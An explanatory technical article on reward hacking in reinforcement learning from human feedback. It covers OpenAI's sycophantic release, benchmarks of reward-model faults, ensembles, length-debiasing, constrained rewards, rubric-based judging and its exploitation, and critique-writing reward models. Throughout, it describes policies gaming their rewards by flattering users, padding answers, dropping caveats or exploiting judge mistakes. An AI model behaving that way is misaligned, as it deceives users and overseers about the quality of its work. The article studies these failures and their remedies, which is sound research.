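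OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. User approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for release, so a policy that had learned to please users would look good on both.

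The two posts are good evidence that a reward can mislead an experienced developer on a large scale. They support few conclusions about scalar reward models in particular, because OpenAI didn't say what form its reward models took. It also didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### Do newer reward models have the same faults?

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open scalar reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers prepared good answers to questions of law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single fault. The faulty versions are almost exactly as long as the originals, so length can't explain a reward model's preference for them. The other 419 pairs come from an older instruction-following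 benchmark.

On the 967 pairs set aside for testing, the reward models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between patterns, as this selection shows.

| Fault in the worse answer | Good answer preferred, average of eight models | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Drops appropriate caveats such as "likely" | 60.0% | 21.4% |
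| Omits part of a legal test | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 66.5% | 44.8% |
| Cites invented cases | 76.8% | 33.9% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 97.0% | 87.1% |

The reward models nearly always gave lower scores to answers that reversed the burden of proof, but two of them usually gave higher scores to answers that sounded more certain than the law allows. Larger models didn't always do better, as the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%, less than one with 3 billion parameters. The model in the first row scored the overconfident answer higher almost four times out of five (last column), so a policy trained against it would probably learn quickly to drop its caveats.

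HARVE is also the name of a method that repairs a reward model without retraining it. A scalar reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state after reading the answer, and w is the list of weights in the output layer. The researchers took each model's three or four worst legal patterns and found the training pairs on which it had preferred the faulty answer. For each pattern, they averaged the difference in h between the faulty and the good answers. This gives a direction in which h tends to move when an answer fools the model. They then changed the weights to

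w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a model has only two weights, w = (3, 4), and the first responds to the fault. With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 4) and the fault no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, they are (−0.75, 4) and the fault lowers the score.

On the patterns chosen for repair, the edit raised the share of correct choices from 62% to 86%, averaged across the eight models. (The paper's main text gives a slightly smaller gain, 21.1 points.) Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data reached only about 70%, but this comparison was limited because it used fewer than 1,000 pairs and left the output layer unchanged. On the patterns not chosen for repair, five models improved and three got worse, by at most 1.9 points.

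Nobody has yet trained a policy against the edited reward models, as Liu, Bo and colleagues acknowledge. That test is worth running because the strengths they chose, from 1.10 to 2.50, are all above 1, so every edited model penalises the faulty direction instead of ignoring it. A policy might then earn reward by going too far the other way, for example by adding caveats to statements that need none. The benchmark's fixed pairs wouldn't show this, since none contains an answer written to exploit the repaired model.

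### Remedies that keep a single score

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the policy had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so a stronger penalty only stopped it earlier on the same curve. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline in gold score, and the policy lost a significant part of its improvement as a result. A developer also has to choose the weight without seeing the gold score, which would show where to stop.

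Another option is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds would raise the gold score by b × d × ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 2.30. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up. Retraining also requires people to keep labelling answers that are increasingly likely to mislead them.

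Reward models trained on the same data will make some different mistakes, so disagreement within an ensemble of them can indicate that a score is unreliable. Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2.0, only because one model scores it far too high. Coste and colleagues tried two more cautious ways to combine the scores, both of which favour the second answer here. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, which is 1 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer gets 2.0 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the second keeps its 1.5.

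With these rules, best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest cautious estimate of its score. Coste and colleagues found no decline in the gold score with either rule for up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With plain averaging, the gold score did decline when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality.

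This is the strongest result for any remedy described here, but the experiments were small. The reward models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and PPO ran for 3,000 steps in most cases. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs, but that even these don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some errors. If all five reward models overrate a padded answer by the same amount, the error adds nothing to the variance, so a variance penalty doesn't correct it. Using the lowest score doesn't either, because every score is equally inflated. Models trained on the same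 labels are likely to share a bias towards padding, since even a slight preference for length in the labels can lead a reward model to rely on it. Ensembles therefore protect better against errors that vary between training runs than against biases in the data.

**Information bottlenecks.** Another method, InfoRM, limits the information about an answer that the reward model can use. The model compresses its internal state into a small code before computing the score. The training loss favors codes that predict which answer people chose and penalizes any other information they retain, so the code should omit features unrelated to the labels.

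However, length and agreement are correlated with the labels. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, knowing which answer is longer supplies about 0.03 bits of the one bit needed to settle an evenly balanced comparison. A tight bottleneck might discard that information, but it would also discard subtle signs of quality that predict the label no better. Length may also survive because a single number for it takes up very little room in the code. The loss favors features that predict the label well, whether or not they are good reasons for a preference.

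Preference As Reward (PAR) leaves the reward model unchanged but changes how training uses its score. It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then applies the sigmoid function to the difference, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.953, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. The policy therefore gains little by pushing an already high score into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

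Bounding the reward with a sigmoid doesn't change which answer scores higher, so it doesn't affect ordinary best-of-n selection. It may also do less under GRPO than under PPO. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, it would turn a group split evenly between 0.953 and 0.998 into rewards of −1 and 1, restoring the incentive to push scores higher that the sigmoid had removed. If a padded answer scores 2 points above a concise one at the start of training, the padded answer still gets the higher reward after the sigmoid is applied.

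The remedies act at different points, so developers can combine them. A KL penalty and a bounded reward weaken the incentive to reach extreme scores, while ensembles and bottlenecks try to make the scores more reliable. None of them can correct a consistent error in the labels. A reward model that writes critiques might correct such an error if it checks an answer's claims instead of reacting to its style. Beating one scalar reward model with no KL penalty would be weak evidence of this, given what Coste and colleagues achieved with five small ones and a light KL penalty. A fair comparison would give both methods the same training labels and compute, and would track the gold score well past the point where it starts to fall for the policy trained against the scalar model.

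## Does scoring several qualities separately prevent reward hacking?

Developers who know of a consistent bias in their labels can try to separate it from the rest of the score. They might give the reward model one output for length and another for everything else, have it rate helpfulness, correctness and conciseness separately, or have a judge mark each answer against written criteria. But PPO and GRPO need one number per answer, so developers must still combine the separate scores, and the results depend heavily on how they do it. Separate scoring can block a hack that somebody foresaw, but it does little about faults that nobody listed, and a policy can also exploit mistakes in how the judge applies the criteria.

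### Taking length out of the score

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave a scalar reward model two output layers instead of one. Both layers read the same internal state, but one produces a quality score and the other a length score. During the reward model's training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people chose, through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Another term in the loss is

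|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with the number of tokens and the quality score doesn't correlate with it at all. Another term pushes the two layers' weights towards being perpendicular, so that they respond to different features of the internal state. The length layer is meant to learn the labels' preference for long answers so that the quality layer doesn't. The researchers then discard the length layer and train the policy on the quality score alone.

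Chen and colleagues built ODIN from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The correlation between ODIN's quality score and response length was −0.03. Its static accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

The near-zero correlation makes the separation look more complete than it was. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN agreed with them in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer. It therefore favoured the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation across answers to many different prompts can still be zero, for instance if prompts that call for long answers also tend to get low scores. But training depends mostly on how answers to the same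 prompt compare, and in those comparisons ODIN still tended to favour longer answers.

ODIN nevertheless produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. They plotted the results against average answer length because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. At 210 tokens and above, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary-model policies had more tuning and could use length penalties and clipped rewards. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers when the lengths were similar, although they had instructions to value brevity.

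These comparisons show better answers at a given length, but not whether quality would eventually fall, because the runs ended after 702 steps and no gold evaluator tracked quality during them. The quality layer was also trained on the same labels as before, so it could have picked up any other bias in them, such as a preference for jargon. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of hacking to future work.

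Some questions do call for a long answer, and a reward model that ignores length may judge these worse. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore kept the length layer and added a third one, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old might get a high w, and a question about what makes garlic spicy a low one. Bu and colleagues call the method adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). They compared it on WebGPT with ODIN and with balancing the training pairs by length. GPT-4o judged the resulting policies against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

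| Reward model | Static accuracy | Policy's average answer | Wins, ties and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 tokens | (baseline) |
| Balanced training pairs | 59.1% | 125 tokens | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 tokens | 28%, 41%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 228 tokens | 37%, 35%, 28% |

The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, so answers still grew longer with ALBM, but only about half as much as with the ordinary reward model. ALBM's advantage over ODIN came entirely from the questions that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive. On those questions, ALBM's win rate was 10 points higher than its loss rate, while ODIN's was 14 points lower. On the other questions, both had win rates 8 points higher than their loss rates.

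The classification is doubtful, however. Bu and colleagues sorted the data by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so a question could count as length-sensitive just because people happened to prefer the longer one. GPT-4o may also have been biased towards longer answers. ALBM itself also has a weakness, because on prompts with a high w the length score rises with every added sentence. Bu and colleagues compared the policies at only one late point in training, so their comparison can't show whether answers to those prompts would have kept growing.

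### Adding scores up, or limiting them

Length is one of several qualities a reward model could score. HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia, contains human ratings of answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model trained on it can predict all five. ArmoRM, another open reward model, predicts a larger set of ratings and combines them using weights that a small network sets based on the prompt. Safety can then count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. Separate ratings help developers see why an answer scored well. But the policy trains on the weighted sum, so a higher score on one quality can offset a lower score on another.

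Suppose the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for conciseness. The policy pads an answer, which raises the helpfulness rating by 1.0, leaves correctness alone and lowers conciseness by 1.0. The reward changes by

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = +0.3.

The padding still raises the policy's total reward, even though it correctly lowers the conciseness rating. A developer could raise the weight on conciseness above 0.5, but the policy might then earn more reward by cutting useful detail.

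A floor works differently. The developer could require a conciseness rating of at least 3 and let training maximise the other two. If padding takes an answer from 3.5 to 2.5, it breaks the requirement however much helpfulness it adds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes constrained RLHF in this form, with one quality to maximise and thresholds that set minimum requirements for the others. A common way to enforce a threshold is to give it an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With λ as the multiplier, the policy in the example receives

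0.5 × helpfulness + 0.3 × correctness + λ × (conciseness − 3).

Training raises λ while average conciseness is below 3 and lowers it when the average is above 3. The padding now changes the reward by 0.5 − λ, so it lowers the reward once λ exceeds 0.5. Because the requirement applies to an average, the policy can still pad some answers if it keeps others short enough.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, combined several reward models, each a good guide to quality only within a certain range. They limited the scores from above with Lagrange multipliers, which they describe as weights that change during training to keep every reward model within its useful range. If helpfulness ratings above 3.2 no longer corresponded to more helpful answers, for example, training would aim for 3.2 and give no credit for exceeding it,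 such as by padding the answer.

The developer has to work out where to set each target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model. The researchers first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted the gold score against the reward to find where the gold score peaked. They then trained again towards that reward while keeping the policy close to the starting model. With only one reward model, this amounts to stopping early at a point already found using the gold evaluator. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a way to search for the targets during a single run, but any such search needs an independent measure of quality.

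Floors and targets prevent a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another, as it can in a weighted sum. But they still depend on accurate scores. If the reward model rates some padded answers as concise, a policy can meet the conciseness floor with those answers. A constraint on conciseness also doesn't detect invented facts.

### Marking answers against a rubric

Rubrics replace a few broad ratings with many narrow questions. Somebody, often a language model, writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In their survey of the field, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use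 a version that allows for undesirable criteria and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

A medical rubric might give 5 points for stating the right dose, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and 2 for not inventing a statistic. An answer that gives the right dose and the advice but invents a statistic scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. An answer that gives the right dose and invents nothing but leaves out the advice scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Because the score is still a weighted sum, the policy can make up for an invented statistic by earning enough points elsewhere.

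A rubric can fail because the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, or because the criteria omit something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their study to measure these failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. The runs in each field differed only in the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs substantially more to run. Both had to write a short explanation before marking each criterion.

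For comparison, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores did not count toward the reward. Because the rubrics were the same, any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's must come from how the models applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Requiring all three to agree makes the measure conservative. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 30%.

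| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.9% medicine, 75.8% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 92.1% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel considered about two-thirds of the policy's newly gained credit to be wrong. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine, where this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Training concentrated on the cases the judge got wrong, even though a judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria might look good enough on a fixed set of answers.

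Part of the rise might have occurred even if the exploitation didn't get worse. Once a policy stops making real improvements, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of whatever it newly credits. But random mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and stood at 0.36 at step 450.

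Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain but staying well above its starting score. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

A language model sorted 53,447 of the mistakes into three groups of similar size. A criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate each group. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as it would if the answer said that plasma volume increases but never mentioned red cells. In 34.6%, it gave credit for a point the answer only implied, for instance through a remark about anaemia in pregnancy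 from which a reader could work out the rest. In 29.4%, it accepted a related but different claim, such as that pregnant women have more blood.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect the general difficulty of marking against rubrics. The mistakes also favour vague, wide-ranging answers that touch on many criteria without quite meeting them.

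Running three large judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require them. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria. Under the weak judge, it shrank for a while and then stalled or widened again, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. A developer could use that point to decide when to stop training. The gap can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out, because it is measured on answers written to satisfy the rubric.

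### When the marking is right and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a good judge is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the starting model and the final policy of the medical run with the strong judge on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

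| Quality, judged without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Errors in marking can't explain this reversal, because the same panel made both judgements. Something made the answers worse but barely lowered their rubric scores. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and only completeness had improved.

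The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that those checking for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those checking for the absence of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

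How bad the result is depends partly on the instructions given to the rubric-free judges. They had to count factual errors and rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer twice as long loses marks even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong. As answers to a given prompt satisfied more of the presence criteria, they made more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.008). The policy seems to have learned to make more claims of roughly the same reliability. A patient looking for one fact would be worse off, but a reader who wanted thorough coverage might not mind.

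Overall quality still fell much less when the strong judge supplied the reward than when the weak one did, since the weak judge's fall was more than twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science. Better marking and better rubrics therefore address different parts of the problem, and a developer who improves only the judge may be misled by the usual tests. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the strong judge rose by nearly half during training, but judges without rubrics preferred the starting model's answers to HealthBench questions in 57% of the cases they could decide. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards the presence of particular content, so its score misses some of the same problems as the training reward.

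Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and used a panel of models to judge the answers. On separate rubric-marking tasks, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another, but no human readers compared whole answers from the two sets. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not retrain with more criteria of absence, which would test their explanation directly.

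### Repairing the rubric or varying it

If the problem is what a rubric omits, a developer could look for omissions before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that automates this search. A language model tries to write an answer that gets full marks under the current rubric despite a serious fault. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia would get full marks if the rubric's only criterion were naming the correct capital. If a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

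With the repaired rubrics, the judge picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. RubricArmor also requires each criterion to check a single requirement, which should make the judge less likely to give full credit to a partial answer.

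Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. They tested them on benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a model to compare whole answers and corrects for their length.

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Rubrics written in one attempt | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
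| Best rival method | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 benchmark comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Even the one-attempt rubrics improved the policies here, so rubric training doesn't always produce answers that look worse to a judge without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on several times as many prompts, so their policy may have had more time to exploit its rubrics.

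These scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether quality peaked and then fell during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call them only "indirect evidence" that the method reduces reward hacking. The attacks also come from a language model trying to anticipate loopholes. A policy may find others over thousands of attempts, especially in how the judge marks a criterion. It can also benefit from an answer that gets a few more marks without getting them all.

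Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left the rubrics unchanged but varied which criteria counted toward the reward. At each training step, they dropped a random share of the criteria for each prompt, usually 30% or 50%, and computed the reward from the rest. They scored all the answers to a prompt in that step on the same criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

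Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and dropout keeps a random five at each step. If an answer beats its rival only on "well organised" and ties on the other nine, its lead is 0.1 under the full rubric, but with dropout it is 0.2 half the time and zero the other half. An answer that leads on six criteria and ties on four is ahead at every step, because at least one of the six always counts. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick erratic but leaves the reward for general improvement fairly steady. The average lead from the trick is still 0.1, so the incentive to use it remains. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer the argument for dropout as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

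One study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for 600 steps on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models on separate benchmarks as the gold evaluator. When no rubric criteria were dropped during training, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72%. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score averaged 30.1% over the last 200 steps.

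The effects were larger in science. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. Over the last 200 steps, the score averaged 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. That gain is useful because dropout needs no extra calls to a judge, but it did not stop the reward hacking. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score ten points higher than dropout's late average. To do that, a developer needs a gold evaluator or some other sign that quality has peaked. The gold evaluator in this experiment cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, though a developer would need it only occasionally.

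Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward tidy organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which removes the repeated reward half the time. They report that this raised the gold score further at the same dropout rate.

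Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. Yang, Guo and colleagues avoided RIFL, which appends a fixed set of criteria penalising known faults, because somebody has to write those criteria. Their gold evaluator also scores answers against rubrics. It can catch a weak judge giving undeserved credit, but a policy that padded its answers with correct, relevant-looking material could score well with both judges.

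## How does a reward model that writes critiques work, and why might it be harder to fool?

A scalar reward model reads an answer once and outputs a number, so it can't first count the words or redo a sum. A reward model that writes a critique can do these things in text, because each sentence it writes becomes part of its input for the next. Because it writes the critique after reading the answer, it can also identify faults that the author of a rubric didn't anticipate. In some designs the critique only informs a scalar score, while in others the text almost entirely determines the judgment.

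### From critique to verdict

The smallest change to a scalar reward model adds a written critique but keeps the scalar output. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) added a scoring layer to a language model and kept the layer that writes text. Their model, CLoud, reads a prompt and one answer and writes a critique. The scoring layer then reads the prompt, answer and critique and outputs the reward.

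CLoud first learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model that stands in for human critics. It then writes its own critiques of the training answers, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, it trains on the comparisons with

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × critique loss.

The critique loss is the negative log-probability of the critique's text, and λ sets its weight. This term keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score.

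Ankner and colleagues also trained ordinary scalar models from the same Llama 3 models on the same comparisons. CLoud was more accurate on RewardBench by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. When the reward models picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt in ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, CLoud's gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 points for the 8-billion model and 0.89 for the 70-billion model. The comparison somewhat favours CLoud, which learned from the larger model's critiques as well as its preference labels, while the scalar models had only the labels.

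Writing critiques didn't always improve the reward model. When the scoring layer trained on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points at the smaller size and 3.03 at the larger. By subtraction, this left CLoud about a point less accurate than the ordinary scalar model at the smaller size. At both sizes, CLoud's picks from 16 answers won less often than the scalar model's. In use, the scoring layer has to read CLoud's own critiques, which differ from the ones it trained on.

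*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* describes Critic-RM, a method that needs no extra supervision. The language model writes its own critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then learns jointly to write critiques and predict rewards.

GenRM (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) has no scoring layer. It reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. Training uses the model's own attempts and favours reasoning that ended in the labelled winner. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes out more of the judging process. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes it as a general-purpose judge that covers several scoring formats and writes its own scoring principles. It writes these principles, which resemble a rubric, for each case before writing a critique and scores.

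RM-R1 and J1 (both 2025) use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason. The judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label, much as a policy can learn mathematics from whether its final answers are right. For reasoning problems, RM-R1 writes its own solution before comparing the candidate solutions. J1 is given each pair of answers in both orders and rewarded for being right both times, which discourages it from favouring whichever answer comes first.

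How these judges compare with scalar models depends heavily on the test. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists averages of 81.4% for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 67.8% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks with a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven test sets with more chat and creative writing. On those, a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 70.4%, between an 8-billion-parameter scalar model (68.7%) and a 70-billion-parameter one (71.8%), while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 57.6%. The models had different training data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of writing a critique. CLoud's comparison isolates it better, but covers only one family of models from 2024.

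### Turning text into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. A judge that picks the better of two answers assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and training can use that probability as the reward. If the judge gives "A" 80% and "B" 20%, answer A gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. For a judge that gives grades, the equivalent reward is the expected score Σ x · p(x), where p(x) is the probability of grade x, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' answer-only judges.

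These probabilities carry less information once the judge has written a critique. A judge that has just written that the dose is wrong will almost certainly give a low grade, so p(x) leaves out the chance that it would have written a different critique. Suppose that 7 out of 10 critiques of an answer would lead to a grade of 8 and the other 3 to a grade of 4. A single critique gives a reward near 8 or near 4, and only an average over many critiques gives 6.8.

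Developers can therefore sample several judgments and average the grades, or take a vote if each judgment names a winner. If five independent judgments are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, but only because the errors are independent. In practice, all five judgments come from the same judge reading the same answers. If padding misleads it every time on 40% of pairs, and it is always right on the rest, five votes are no better than one. On a pair where padding fools the judge 70% of the time, taking the majority of five votes even lowers accuracy, from 30% to 16%. Like ensembles of scalar reward models, voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

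Averaging over up to 16 critiques per answer improved CLoud's accuracy only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points. Even there, the gain was consistent only for solutions of one or two sentences.

Judges also tend to be worse at grading answers one at a time than at choosing between them. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models on both tasks. GPT-4.1 was right 74.6% of the time when it chose the best answer from a set, but 53.1% when it graded each answer separately. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to ties, which they counted as errors. Ties are a problem in training too, because a group of answers that all get the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. Comparing answers in pairs avoids most ties but takes more computation, since a group of eight contains 28 pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by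 running a double-elimination tournament and converting the results into scores.

### The argument for resistance

The case for expecting a critique-writing judge to resist reward hacking rests on four premises:

1. The critique is about the answer's content, not its style.
2. The verdict follows from the critique.
3. The judge's knowledge from pretraining carries over to answers unlike those in its preference data.
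4. The policy can't easily find answers that draw a wrong critique.

If all four were true, a policy would have to fix real faults to earn more reward. All four are open to objection.

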